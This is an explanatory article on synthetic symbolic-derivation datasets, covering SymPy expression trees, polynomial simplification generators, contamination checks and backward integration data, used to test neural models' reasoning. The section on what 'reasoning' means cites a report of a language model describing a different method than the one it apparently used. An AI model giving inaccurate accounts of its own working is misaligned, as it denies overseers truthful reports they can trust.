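# Synthetic symbolic derivations with verified steps as a test of reasoning in neural models

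## Symbolic derivations as a test of reasoning

A symbolic derivation is a sequence of mathematical expressions or equations in which each one follows from earlier ones by a stated kind of step. Examples include multiplying out brackets line by line and solving an equation as a school textbook does. Computer algebra software can generate very large numbers of derivations with their intermediate lines, and researchers use them to test neural networks. The intermediate lines allow a grader to check a network's working as well as its final answer.

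Interest in the steps of a derivation grew out of a success at producing final answers. In December 2019, *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, by Lample and Charton (2019) at Facebook, reported a neural network that took a function and output its integral without any intermediate steps. On unseen problems of the kind it had trained on, its first answer was right more than 93% of the time. A correct integral is usually easy to confirm by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function, but this checks only the answer, not how the network reached it. The network may have applied something like integration by parts, recognised an expression similar to one in its training data, or done something no textbook has a name for, and the output would look the same in each case.

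### Expressions as trees and as sequences

All of this work depends on computer algebra libraries, which manipulate mathematical expressions exactly, as symbols rather than decimal approximations. For example, a computer algebra library keeps √2 as it is instead of converting it to 1.41421 as a pocket calculator would, so squaring it gives exactly 2. The library that recurs throughout this literature is SymPy, a free library for the programming language Python. Such software must avoid simplifications that hold only for some values. In an example from *SymPy* (2017), a paper by the library's developers, SymPy leaves √(t²) unchanged until the user declares t positive, because simplifying it to t would be wrong for t = −3.

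SymPy represents an expression as a tree. For xy + 2, the top node is an addition whose two children are the number 2 and a multiplication, and the multiplication has x and y as its children. Operations such as differentiation and simplification take trees as input and return trees. Two different trees can represent the same mathematical object. For example, SymPy's ordinary equality operator returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, because one tree has a power at the top and the other has an addition. To test whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, an equivalence check subtracts one from the other, simplifies the difference, and checks whether the result is zero.

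Neural networks built for translation read sequences, so the expression tree has to be flattened into one. The familiar infix notation puts each operator between its operands, the expressions it combines, as in `2 + 3 * (5 + 2)`. Prefix notation puts each operator before its operands, so the same expression becomes `+ 2 * 3 + 5 2`. The first plus sign applies to the next two complete expressions, `2` and `* 3 + 5 2`, and the second of these multiplies 3 by the sum of 5 and 2. Prefix needs no brackets, and each tree corresponds to exactly one prefix sequence. Lample and Charton chose it partly because it is shorter. It is less clear whether prefix also helps the network. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes later work that found it a poor fit for this kind of network, because an operator can end up far from its operands.

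The network is a sequence-to-sequence Transformer, a design originally developed for machine translation. It reads the input as tokens, which are single symbols such as an operator, a variable or a digit, and turns each into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens. It then writes the output one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the input and what it has written so far. Training uses pairs of problems and solutions, without any explicit rules of calculus, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right solutions more probable. At test time, the network either picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers as it goes and produces a ranked list of perhaps 50 candidates.

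### The one-shot results of 2019

A few months before the integration result, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a simpler task in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*. They trained a translation network to turn unsimplified polynomials into simplified ones, such as `(2*y) + (1+(y*y))` into `y^2+2*y+1`. The network got 99.2% of test problems right when they had one variable and only addition and multiplication, but 71.8% when they had three variables and powers. Almost every wrong output was still a valid polynomial, and between 18% and 64% of the wrong outputs, depending on the data set, were wrong only in their constants.

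Lample and Charton worked on a far larger scale, with 80 million pairs of functions and integrals. They generated some pairs by running SymPy's integrator on random functions (forward generation), some by differentiating random functions and using the originals as the integrals (backward generation), and the rest by integration by parts. With greedy decoding, their network solved between 93.6% and 98.4% of the test integrals, depending on the generator, but only 77.6% of first-order differential equations and 43.0% of second-order ones. The second-order figure rose to 81.2% when a correct answer anywhere among 50 candidates counted. On 500 backward problems, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time, while the commercial program Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%.

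These scores apply to a particular population of problems. The training and test distributions are the populations from which the training examples and test problems are drawn. Problems held back for testing are new to the network but of the same kind as the training examples. Lample and Charton also tested what happens when the two distributions differ. The percentages below count a problem as solved if any of 50 candidates is right.

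| Training examples | Forward test problems | Backward test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2 | 17.2 |
| Backward only | 27.5 | 99.7 |
| Forward, backward and by parts | 94.3 | 99.7 |

The network trained only on backward examples failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Lample and Charton attribute this to backward examples tending to have long questions and short answers, so the network learns that integration makes expressions shorter. That pattern comes from the generator rather than from calculus.

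Even within one distribution, the test problems may be less new than they look. In a 2020 update to their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues replaced every constant in the integration data with a placeholder and ignored plus and minus signs. After these changes, 24% of the integration-by-parts test problems, 35% of the forward ones and 75% of the backward ones had no match in the training set.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed the work within the month in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called it impressive but criticized the comparison with Mathematica. The comparison used only backward problems, and a typical backward problem is a very long expression with a much shorter integral. Mathematica's makers had little reason to care about such problems. Later work supports this objection. Shafiq and colleagues credit Davis with being the first to point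 out the lopsided lengths in the data, and they describe later generators built to correct them. SymPy's results also show that the choice of problems decides whether the network or SymPy looks better at integration. SymPy solved only about 30% of the backward test problems. It solved all of the forward problems, because Lample and Charton had discarded the functions it could not integrate.

Davis also objected that the network always gives an answer, even though most complicated functions have no integral that can be written with elementary functions, so any answer for them is wrong. The network also could not have integrated sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), which equals 1, because the system did not simplify its input first, as Charton confirmed to Davis. Davis also criticized the system's reliance on conventional algebra software to make its training data and check its answers. He compared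 it to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has learned no concepts or rules and has only a feel for what integrals look like after 80 million examples.

The complaints about the test set show that the scores do not establish that the network grasps the rules. In the remark about the student, Davis goes further and asserts, with little direct evidence, that it does not grasp them. Some of the 2019 results suggest otherwise. A network trained only on forward examples, all of which SymPy had solved, also solved some integrals that SymPy could not. For one differential equation, the top ten candidates were all valid solutions written in different ways, although the training did not require this.

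*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) provided better evidence by testing the released network on much easier problems. The network integrates 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it answers (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). Both problems can be solved by dividing the outer coefficient by the inner one and changing cosine to sine. With coefficients up to 100, a range that the training data covers, the network's first answer was wrong on 28.2% of cosine problems of this form, but it was never wrong on logarithm problems with two coefficients in the same positions. The cosine rule seems to be harder because it requires a division, while the logarithm rule only requires copying the coefficients into a template. The network may therefore have learned some rules and not others, and this cannot be seen from a single accuracy figure.

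### Polynomial simplification, step by step

None of these tests looks at the network's working, because there is none to look at. Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021), in *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, made this their complaint about both one-shot studies. Integration bundles many steps together, and a network that learns only to output the result leaves it unclear how it solves anything. They moved to easier mathematics and asked for the steps. A problem in their dataset is a sum of products, such as

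(2y²)(3y + 4) + (5x² + xy)(3x)(2),

and the task is to reach its normal form, a sum of distinct monomials (single terms like 6x²y) in a fixed order. The derivation first tidies each factor, then multiplies out each product, which gives 6y³ + 8y² for the first and 30x³ + 6x²y for the second, and finally adds the results. The generator uses SymPy to produce the problem together with all of these lines, under restrictions that leave exactly one reference line to come next at every point. Agarwal and colleagues call the whole sequence a proof. The mathematics is at the level of secondary school, which is an advantage for this purpose: when a model goes wrong, the grader can see at which step, and whether the trouble lay in the algebra or in the arithmetic.

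Some tests still grade only the final answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which tests 39 language models, extracts the final answer from each response and uses SymPy to check whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. If that check fails or is inconclusive, another language model judges the final answer instead. Such models do write out steps, but Shafiq and colleagues point out, in discussing symbolic integration, that they do so without any validation that the steps are correct.

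### What "the model reasons" can mean

Suppose a model writes out its steps for the polynomial above and reaches the right normal form. If someone concludes from this that the model reasons, they could mean any of three things, and each needs a different test.

People who say that a model reasons through a derivation might mean that its written steps are correct. A program can check this line by line, either with an equivalence check or by comparison with the reference sequence. It does so without any information about the model, so a model that had memorised the entire derivation would pass.

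People who say a model reasons might mean that it applies rules that carry over to new problems. The table above shows why correct steps on familiar problems can't establish this. The test has to vary the problems, for example by using larger coefficients, more variables or a different generator. It doesn't require written steps. Welleck and colleagues, for example, tested for transferable rules in a network that shows no working. A model that has such rules can still write incorrect steps, since it might expand brackets properly in every new problem but get 17 × 23 wrong.

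Saying that a model reasons might also mean that its written steps produce the answer. A model could reach the normal form by some other route and write plausible lines beside it. Every line might be right, on new problems as well as old ones, without contributing to the answer. Shafiq and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic on a language model that appears to add whole numbers by an unusual method but described a different one when asked to explain its working. Checking the lines cannot show whether they contributed to the answer. For that, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by altering a line and seeing whether the answer changes, or look inside the network.

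In the polynomial task, a model can build a derivation one line at a time, with each line it writes becoming its next input. The original problem is included only in the first input, so the final answer has to depend on the intermediate lines. A language model that writes the whole derivation in one pass has the problem in its context throughout, so it can reach the answer without using the intermediate steps.

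## Generating polynomials and their simplification steps

The generator built by Agarwal and colleagues always starts from a random sum of products, in which each factor is a sum of a few terms. All coefficients are positive whole numbers, so terms never cancel.

Earlier generators allowed much more variety. Piotrowski and colleagues built their polynomials recursively. Their program picked a random symbol, stopped if it was a variable or a constant, and otherwise repeated the process for each of the operator's operands. This could put sums inside products inside further sums. Agarwal and colleagues gave up such nesting because it makes a unique sequence of steps hard to define. Their fixed shape also lets the generator use any sample within its size limits, because every sum of products has a normal form. Lample and Charton, by contrast, had to discard random functions that SymPy could not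 integrate.

Those limits need care because small factors can multiply out to a long expression with large numbers. Piotrowski and colleagues handled this by keeping their inputs to about 25 symbols on average and at most 50, with only the first few natural numbers as constants. Agarwal and colleagues instead set separate limits for the factors, each multiplied-out product and the final polynomial.

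### Sampling a starting polynomial

The generator first chooses the variables, the number of products, and the maximum degree allowed for any term of the simplified polynomial. These choices apply to the whole polynomial. (The degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, so x²y has degree 3.) The generator then calls the procedure BuildProduct once for each product.

BuildProduct chooses a target number of factors and calls BuildFactor to make them one at a time. BuildFactor samples a number of terms, then a degree and a coefficient for each term. For a term of degree 4, it draws four variables with repetition allowed. If it draws x, y, x and x, the term contains x³y.

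After each factor, BuildProduct multiplies together the factors it has so far and works out how much room is left for the next one:

- The remaining degree falls by the degree of the new factor.
- The next factor may have at most as many terms as the product's term limit divided by the number of terms so far.
- The next factor's coefficients may be at most the product's coefficient limit divided by the largest coefficient so far.

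Take a product that may have degree 4, eight terms and coefficients up to 40, made of factors with at most three terms and coefficients up to 8. Suppose the first factor is 4x² + 3x + 1. The next factor can have degree 2 at most and no more than two terms, since 8/3 is less than 3. The coefficient rule would allow 40/4 = 10, but the factor limit of 8 still applies. If the second factor is 5x + 2, the product so far is

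20x³ + 23x² + 11x + 2.

The third factor can now have degree at most 1 and up to two terms, and its coefficients must be 1 because 40/23 is less than 2. If BuildFactor returns x, the finished product is 20x⁴ + 23x³ + 11x² + 2x, which is within every limit.

Later factors have tighter limits than earlier ones, so degrees and coefficients would tend to shrink from left to right. BuildProduct removes this pattern by shuffling the factors at the end. It also stops early if the allowed degree is used up, so a product can have fewer factors than planned.

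BuildFactor can generate two terms of the same degree, as in 2x + 3x + 1, and the first stage of the simplification combines them. In one variable, with three terms and degrees drawn independently from 0 to 3, at least two terms share a degree 62.5% of the time.

### Samples that break the limits

The rules for degree and number of terms are safe. Degrees add when factors multiply, and a product can't have more terms than the number of terms in one factor times the number in the other. The coefficient rule is not safe, because it ignores what happens when like terms (terms with the same variables and exponents) add up. Suppose the product limit is 40 and the first factor is 5x + 5. The rule allows coefficients up to 40/5 = 8 in the next factor, so BuildFactor may return 8x + 8. But

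(5x + 5)(8x + 8) = 40x² + 80x + 40,

and the middle coefficient is twice the limit. The same thing can happen in the longer example above. If the third factor is x + 1 instead of x, all its coefficients are 1, as the rule requires, but the finished product contains 43x³.

The generator has to reject samples whose coefficients exceed the limit and try again. A product of two long factors creates more like terms than a product in which one factor is a single term, so it is more likely to exceed the limit. Tight coefficient limits therefore favour short factors, and raising the limits to test a model on larger numbers also changes the mix of polynomials.

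One way to avoid the problem is to keep coefficients from growing. *CALT* (2025) presents a library for training Transformers on computer algebra and includes a task of multiplying polynomials in two variables, where each factor has degree at most 2 and at most three terms. In another version of the task, the generator replaces each coefficient with its remainder after division by 7, which leaves only seven possible coefficients. The network got 81.2% of the ordinary products right but only 31.7% of the products modulo 7. Writing intermediate steps first raised its accuracy on the products modulo 7 to 74.2%.

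### The dataset configurations

Agarwal and colleagues generate polynomials in one or two variables, with six sets of limits for each number of variables. MEDIUM COEFF is the default, and most of the others each change one kind of limit.

| Setting | Largest coefficient (polynomial / product / factor) | Highest degree (polynomial / factor) | Most terms (product / factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL COEFF | 60 / 20 / 5 | 6 / 3 | 8 / 3 |
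| MEDIUM COEFF | 120 / 40 / 8 | 6 / 3 | 8 / 3 |
| LARGE COEFF | 300 / 100 / 10 | 6 / 3 | 8 / 3 |
| MEDIUM DEGREE | 120 / 40 / 8 | 12 / 5 | 8 / 3 |
| MEDIUM TERMS | 120 / 40 / 8 | 6 / 3 | 20 / 4 |
| NO BACKTRACK | 10,125 / 3,375 / 5 | 9 / 3 | 27 / 3 |

MEDIUM TERMS also allows up to five products, with up to four factors in each.

In NO BACKTRACK, the limits are so high that the generator never has to reject a factor or a product. They are the largest values that can occur with three products of three factors each. Multiplying out three factors of three terms gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 partial terms. Each factor's coefficients are at most 5, so each partial term has a coefficient of at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. In the worst case, all 27 are like terms and their coefficients add up to 27 × 125 = 3,375, as in (5x + 5x + 5x)³ = (15x)³ = 3,375x³. Three such products add up to 10,125x³. The degree limit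 of 9 comes from multiplying three factors of degree 3.

In the three COEFF settings, the polynomial-level coefficient limit has no effect if there are at most three products. It is always three times the product limit, so a sum of three acceptable products can't exceed it. A sum of five products, as in MEDIUM TERMS, can exceed it, because five coefficients of 40 add up to 200 and the limit is 120.

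NO BACKTRACK makes the intermediate and final numbers very large and removes the preference for short factors that rejection causes. A drop in accuracy from MEDIUM COEFF to NO BACKTRACK could come from either change. A poster by Agarwal and colleagues overstates the setting as "maxing out everything at once", since its factors have coefficients no larger than those in SMALL COEFF, and MEDIUM DEGREE allows higher degrees.

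### From the starting polynomial to the normal form

Agarwal and colleagues name three types of step. A facstep simplifies factors by collecting like terms, a mulstep multiplies out factors within a product, and a sumstep adds the results. All the facsteps come first, then all the mulsteps, then the sumsteps.

Every derivation has two versions. In the COARSE version, a facstep simplifies all the factors of one product, a mulstep multiplies out one whole product, and a single sumstep adds all the products. The table shows the COARSE derivation of one polynomial.

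| Step | Type | Line after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (2x + 3x)(x + y + 3y) + (3x)(2y + 2)(2) + (2y)(x + 3) |
| 1 | facstep | (5x)(x + 4y) + (3x)(2y + 2)(2) + (2y)(x + 3) |
| 2 | mulstep | (5x² + 20xy) + (3x)(2y + 2)(2) + (2y)(x + 3) |
| 3 | mulstep | (5x² + 20xy) + (12xy + 12x) + (2y)(x + 3) |
| 4 | mulstep | (5x² + 20xy) + (12xy + 12x) + (2xy + 6y) |
| 5 | sumstep | 5x² + 34xy + 12x + 6y |

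The starting lines in the dataset also include exponents of 1, as in 3x¹, which facsteps remove. The example leaves these exponents out. If it included them, the second and third products would need facsteps too.

In the FINER version, a facstep tidies a single term, a mulstep multiplies only two factors, and a sumstep adds only two products. The same derivation then takes eight steps instead of five. Collecting 2x + 3x and collecting y + 3y become separate facsteps. The second product needs two mulsteps, which turn (3x)(2y + 2)(2) first into (6xy + 6x)(2) and then into 12xy + 12x. The final addition also splits in two, with this line in between:

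(5x² + 32xy + 12x) + (2xy + 6y).

A product of n factors takes n − 1 FINER mulsteps, and a sum of n products takes n − 1 FINER sumsteps. A sum of three products with three factors each therefore takes six mulsteps and two sumsteps in the FINER version, compared with three mulsteps and one sumstep in the COARSE version. The FINER version requires less algebra in each step but gives the model more steps in which to make a mistake.

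Every step becomes one training example, with the current line as the input and the next line as the target. The input doesn't name the type of step or mark the part of the line to change, so the model has to work out both.

The terms in the last line are in lexicographic order, sorted by descending power of x and then by descending power of y, so 34xy comes before 12x, and 12x before 6y. The worked example in Agarwal and colleagues' paper departs slightly from this order. It ends in 30x³ + 6y³ + 6x²y + 8y², although 6x²y should come before 6y³.

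Which variable comes first is a convention. If y came before x, the normal form of the example above would be 34xy + 6y + 5x² + 12x. A more recent generator, in *Learning to Coordinate Symbolic Tools* (2026), samples the order of the variables separately from the polynomial, so the correct answer for the same polynomial can depend on the order specified in the problem. It also draws nonzero coefficients from −10 to 10, so terms can cancel, unlike in Agarwal and colleagues' data.

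### Stopping SymPy from simplifying too soon

A program that records unsimplified lines has to stop SymPy from simplifying expressions automatically. *Advanced Expression Manipulation*, a tutorial in SymPy's documentation, shows that x + x turns into 2x as soon as a user enters it. The sum 2x + 3x likewise becomes 5x, so if the generator built the example above in the ordinary way, the first product would already be (5x)(x + 4y), and there would be no facstep to record. Some of the multiplication would also disappear, because SymPy combines numerical coefficients and the second product would start out as 6x(2y + 2) instead of (3x)(2y + 2)(2). SymPy also expands 2(x + y) into 2x + 2y.

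According to the glossary in SymPy's documentation, this automatic simplification happens while SymPy is constructing the expression. The user can prevent it only by setting `evaluate=False` at that moment. With this option, x + x stays as it is, but if the user then adds another x, SymPy evaluates everything and returns 3x. A generator could therefore lose a factor's unsimplified form just by combining the factor with something else.

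The tutorial describes a more durable method, a wrapper called `UnevaluatedExpr`. If the second x in x + x is wrapped and the user adds another x, the result is 2x + x, with the wrapped x still separate. Wrapping x + x directly gives 2x, though, because SymPy adds the two terms before applying the wrapper. To keep the sum intact, the user has to build it with `evaluate=False` and then wrap it. Calling the `doit()` method later lets SymPy simplify the wrapped expression, which is what a program needs when it reaches a facstep.

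A generator can avoid part of this problem by keeping the factors in a list and multiplying them only at a mulstep. BuildProduct returns its factors as a list, which keeps them separate, but the terms inside each factor still need protection.

In *Automatic Simplification*, a note on the SymPy developers' wiki, Meurer argues that a rule should run automatically only if it is correct, always makes the expression simpler, is fast in every case, and is so trivial that nobody would ever want to avoid it. The last condition fails for anyone who generates derivations, because they want to record the trivial steps too.

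The generator also has to impose its own order on terms to store exactly one correct next line. SymPy sorts the parts of a sum or product by criteria that have no mathematical significance, and may print them in yet another order. For example, a user who enters 1 + x gets back x + 1. If a generator flattened SymPy's internal tree into a prefix sequence, the order of terms could differ from the printed line.

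### Keeping test problems out of training

Agarwal and colleagues generate new examples in batches throughout training instead of using a fixed training set, so a test problem could appear in training by chance. To prevent this, they first generate the derivations for testing and validation (the data used to choose between versions of a model) and save the endpoint of each one, which is its final line in normal form. They then make sure that no training input simplifies to a saved endpoint.

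Comparing endpoints is stricter than comparing starting polynomials. For example, (2x)(3x) + (x)(4) and (6x)(x) + (2x)(2) both simplify to 6x² + 4x. If either is in the test set, the other can't appear in training, and neither can any intermediate line that leads to the same result. *Learning to Coordinate Symbolic Tools* uses different random seeds to generate training and evaluation data, which does not by itself stop a polynomial from appearing in both.

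The precaution was a response to the overlaps that Piotrowski and colleagues had found in Lample and Charton's integration data. In their own polynomial data, Piotrowski and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of the test inputs were copies of training inputs with the variables renamed. Removing these lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2%. When they ignored the values of the constants, 8% to 42% of the test polynomials matched one in the training data.

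Excluding training problems whose endpoints exactly match a test endpoint does not remove near matches. If 6x² + 4x is a test endpoint, the training data can still contain problems that lead to 6x² + 5x. With two variables, it can also contain a test problem with x and y swapped.

The individual steps also repeat. A mulstep changes only one product, and that product may have appeared in training alongside different ones. In the one-variable SMALL COEFF setting, a term has one of five coefficients and one of four degrees, so there are at most 20 × 20 = 400 ways to multiply one term by another. A training set of millions of steps will contain nearly all of them many times. A model has to learn these multiplications from examples, so the repetition is not a flaw, but it means that a new test polynomial may consist largely of parts that appeared in training, combined in a new way.

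### Estimating the number of possible problems

If a setting allows only a few million polynomials, a long training run could cover most of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how many there are, using a method that ecologists also use to count animals. An ecologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake can catch and mark some, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. If few do, the lake probably holds many fish. In the same way, Agarwal and colleagues generated two sets of polynomials, of sizes S₁ and S₂, and counted the matches between them, R. If all X possible polynomials are equally likely, the expected number of matches is S₁ × S₂ / X, which gives the estimate

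X = S₁ × S₂ / R.

Each set contained 5 million polynomials. For the smallest one-variable setting, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that there were 104 million starting polynomials, which corresponds to about 240,000 matches between the sets. They estimated the number of endpoints in the same way. The table gives all their results in millions.

| Setting | Starting polynomials, one variable | Endpoints, one variable | Starting polynomials, two variables | Endpoints, two variables |
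|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL COEFF | 104 | 8.24 | 184 | 27.4 |
| MEDIUM COEFF | 179 | 16.3 | 325 | 42.4 |
| LARGE COEFF | 289 | 32 | 507 | 68.8 |
| NO BACKTRACK | 324 | 54.9 | 538 | 104 |
| MEDIUM DEGREE | 459 | 67.4 | 902 | 144 |
| MEDIUM TERMS | 866 | 31.5 | 1,730 | 801 |

However, the polynomials are not equally likely. The generator gives low and high degrees the same probability, although there are far more polynomials of degree 6 than of degree 3, so each polynomial of degree 3 comes up more often than one of degree 6. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, this makes matches more frequent and the estimate too low.

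The size of the error depends on the collision probability, which *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) defines as the chance that independent samples coincide. For two samples, it is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the polynomials,

C = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_X².

The expected number of matches is S₁ × S₂ × C, so the method estimates 1/C. If all X polynomials are equally likely, C is 1/X and the estimate is correct on average. If some are more likely than others, C is larger and the method underestimates X. *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017) uses the same effect to detect distributions that are far from uniform, for which its estimate of the number of possible outcomes is too low.

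For NO BACKTRACK with one variable, the collision method gave 324 million, which is too low by a factor of more than a trillion. This setting is easy to check by hand because the generator rejects nothing. There are four ways to choose three different degrees from 0 to 3 and 5³ = 125 ways to choose the coefficients, so there are 500 factors with three terms of different degrees. Ignoring order, these factors alone form about 21 million products of three factors, and more than 10²¹ sums of three such products.

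The estimate still shows how often the generator repeats itself, but a small group of very common polynomials can determine its value. Suppose 1% of samples were spread evenly over 30,000 short polynomials and the other 99% never repeated. The estimate would then be 300 million, close to the figure for NO BACKTRACK, even though almost every sample was new.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the estimated number of possible starting polynomials is often at least 25 times larger than the number of examples their models needed in training. The margin is much smaller for endpoints. In the one-variable SMALL COEFF setting, a model trained to write only the final answer saw about 5 million examples, while the estimated number of endpoints was 8.24 million. That estimate corresponds to about 3 million matches between the two sets of 5 million. Without the rule that keeps test endpoints out of training,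 the model could have already seen the answers to many test problems in this setting.

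## Other ways to generate derivations

The polynomial generator can follow a fixed procedure because multiplying out and collecting terms always leads to the normal form. Integration has no comparably simple procedure, and the result a physicist seeks by manipulating equations may have no standard form. For these areas, researchers have built generators that apply operations at random or work backwards from the answer.

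### Applying random operations

*A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers* (Meadows, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) generates derivations with a program that starts from a random equation, the premise, and keeps applying random operations to the equations it already has. The program doesn't decide in advance where a derivation should end.

To build a premise, the program applies a function such as the logarithm to a random letter, or combines two letters by addition, a power or a similar operation. It may then apply more operators to the result, up to a set limit. This expression becomes the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is a new function of the same letters. Two of the resulting premises are z(n, f) = f + n and Q(x) = log(x). The program then repeats this loop:

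1. Choose whether the next operator takes no inputs, one or two, and pick an operator of that kind.
2. If it needs an input, pick an earlier equation. If it needs another, pick a variable, number, expression or equation from the derivation so far.
3. Apply the operator with SymPy.
4. If the new equation passes the validity checks, store it with an annotation that gives the operator and its inputs. Otherwise, try again.

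There are 18 operators. Two need no input, and either introduce a new premise or give a new name to an existing expression. Seven take one equation: sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, expansion, and the evaluation of derivatives and integrals. The other nine also take a second input. They are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, differentiation, integration and two forms of substitution. Differentiation only writes the derivative sign in front of both sides, and a separate step evaluates it. A short run could look like this:

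| Line | Equation | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q(x) = log(x) | premise |
| 2 | d/dx Q(x) = d/dx log(x) | differentiate, line 1, x |
| 3 | e^Q(x) = x | exponential, line 1 |
| 4 | d/dx Q(x) = 1/x | evaluate derivatives, line 2 |
| 5 | x · d/dx Q(x) = 1 | multiply, line 4, x |

Line 3 is correct, but no later line uses it. The program is supposed to remove such lines by keeping only the steps that belong together. Line 5 depends on line 4, which depends on line 2, which depends on line 1, so four lines should remain. If the user asked for five, the program discards the derivation and starts again.

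Meadows and colleagues admit that the extraction sometimes fails, so some of their derivations contain steps whose results are never used. They argue that this should not affect their results, since the final equation still depends on an earlier one unless it is a new premise. Their argument is reasonable for their tests, which ask a model whether the final equation fits the derivation and its annotation. The unused steps would matter more if a model had to reproduce every line, because it would lose marks for leaving them out.

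The validity checks reject equations longer than 250 characters and trivial ones such as x = x, and the program avoids repeating steps. Hundreds of attempted steps can fail during one derivation. On a mid-range laptop, 100 derivations with an average of six equations took 71 minutes, or about 7 seconds per step. At that rate, a million derivations would take about 16 months.

This design covers much more mathematics than the polynomial generator, including calculus and steps that combine several earlier lines. But the next line is no longer unique. Even when the derivation consists only of Q(x) = log(x), there are at least 11 correct ways to continue: four functions, five arithmetic operations with x, differentiation and integration. The derivation so far doesn't determine which of them the generator drew, so a model needs the annotation as an instruction.

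Meadows and colleagues also deliberately make some choices more likely than others. They favour recent equations, to imitate how mathematicians work, so the last of three equations is twice as likely to be picked as the first. They also favour calculus and substitution. As a side effect of the method, equations with a single function on the left-hand side are too common in the data, because every premise has this form. The length limit probably adds another imbalance, since a long derivation can only stay within it if most of its operations keep the equations short.

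In line 5 above, the program multiplied by x because it drew "multiply" and "x" at random, whereas a textbook author would do so to clear a fraction and get a result that is useful later. Derivations generated this way can test whether a model recognises or carries out a correct step, but not whether it can choose a useful one.

### Starting from the answer

A generator can choose the answer first and build the problem from it, as in Lample and Charton's backward data. If their program generates the function x sin(x), the problem is to integrate its derivative, sin(x) + x cos(x). Differentiation is fast and always possible, so the generator never has to solve an integral.

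The program is much less likely to produce the integral of x cos(x) alone as a problem, because it would have to draw exactly x sin(x) + cos(x), the answer, for the unwanted terms in the derivative to cancel. The chance of drawing the right answer falls quickly as the answer gets longer. Lample and Charton point out that the integral of x³ sin(x) contains 15 operators, so a random generator will almost never produce it.

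Simple recursive generators of random functions favour some tree shapes over others, so Lample and Charton designed an algorithm that gives every tree shape of the same size the same probability. In backward generation, however, this evens out only the answers. Backward questions average 70 tokens and their answers average 21, while forward questions average 19 and their answers average 50.

Integration by parts fills some of the gap. The program draws two functions F and G, with derivatives f and g. If it already knows the integral of fG, it can work out another one:

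∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

With F = x and G = sin(x), integration by parts uses the known integral of sin(x), which is −cos(x), to find the integral of x cos(x), which becomes a new example. Adding such examples to the backward training data raised accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), which proposes a different generator, questions whether mixing the methods removes the bias or just teaches the network each method's patterns.

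Every problem in backward data has an answer by construction, so the data can never include a function like e^(x²), which has no elementary integral. This helps explain Davis's complaint that the network always gives an answer.

Lample and Charton's differential equations have a gap of another kind. Their program might start from the solution y = x log(c/x), where c is an arbitrary constant. It solves for c, which gives c = x e^(y/x), and differentiates both sides so that c disappears. After simplification, the equation is

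xy′ − y + x = 0.

This works only if the program can solve for c, so Lample and Charton let c occur only once in the solution, which rules out solutions such as c log(x + c).

Backward generation provides an answer but not a usable derivation. A student asked to integrate sin(x) + x cos(x) would probably split the sum and integrate the second part by parts. The generator's record, read in reverse, shows only that the expression came from applying the product rule to x sin(x), the answer the student is looking for.

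The same problem arises in algebra. Lee, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, train networks to take a polynomial apart into an outer and an inner polynomial. Their generator draws both parts, substitutes one into the other and expands. For example, the outer polynomial u² + 3u and the inner polynomial x² + x give

(x² + x)² + 3(x² + x) = x⁴ + 2x³ + 4x² + 3x.

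Users can separately set the coefficients, degree, number of variables and number of terms of each part. Lee and colleagues store only the two parts, but the generator could easily save the lines of the expansion too, which resemble the polynomial derivations of Agarwal and colleagues. In reverse, however, these lines would begin by splitting 4x² into x² + 3x², which nobody would have a reason to do without already knowing the answer.

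A generator can get more natural steps by recording a program as it solves problems in the forward direction. Shafiq and colleagues describe a 2024 dataset by Sharma and colleagues, who ran SymPy's step-by-step integrator and collected 2 million pairs of functions and rules that apply to them. A network trained on this data to choose the rules cut the number of steps to about a sixth, so a working solver can take far more steps than necessary. The network also helped SymPy solve some integrals it previously could not.

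### Scrambling an expression and storing the way back

Reversing steps makes more sense when each reversed step is also an ordinary step in a forward derivation. *Learning to Unscramble* (Shih, 2026) uses this to generate simplification problems from particle physics. Its program starts with a simple expression, complicates it by applying random identities, and stores the moves that undo them.

One of the two tasks involves the dilogarithm, a function written Li₂ that often appears in calculations about particles. Shih uses three identities, which hold if one ignores leftover constants and logarithms:

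- Reflection replaces Li₂(z) with −Li₂(1 − z).
- Inversion replaces Li₂(z) with −Li₂(1/z).
- Duplication replaces Li₂(z) with −Li₂(−z) + ½Li₂(z²).

Suppose the simple expression is 2Li₂(x). The program might scramble it in two moves:

| Move | Expression after the move |
|---|---|
| start | 2Li₂(x) |
| duplication on Li₂(x) | −2Li₂(−x) + Li₂(x²) |
| reflection on Li₂(−x) | 2Li₂(1 + x) + Li₂(x²) |

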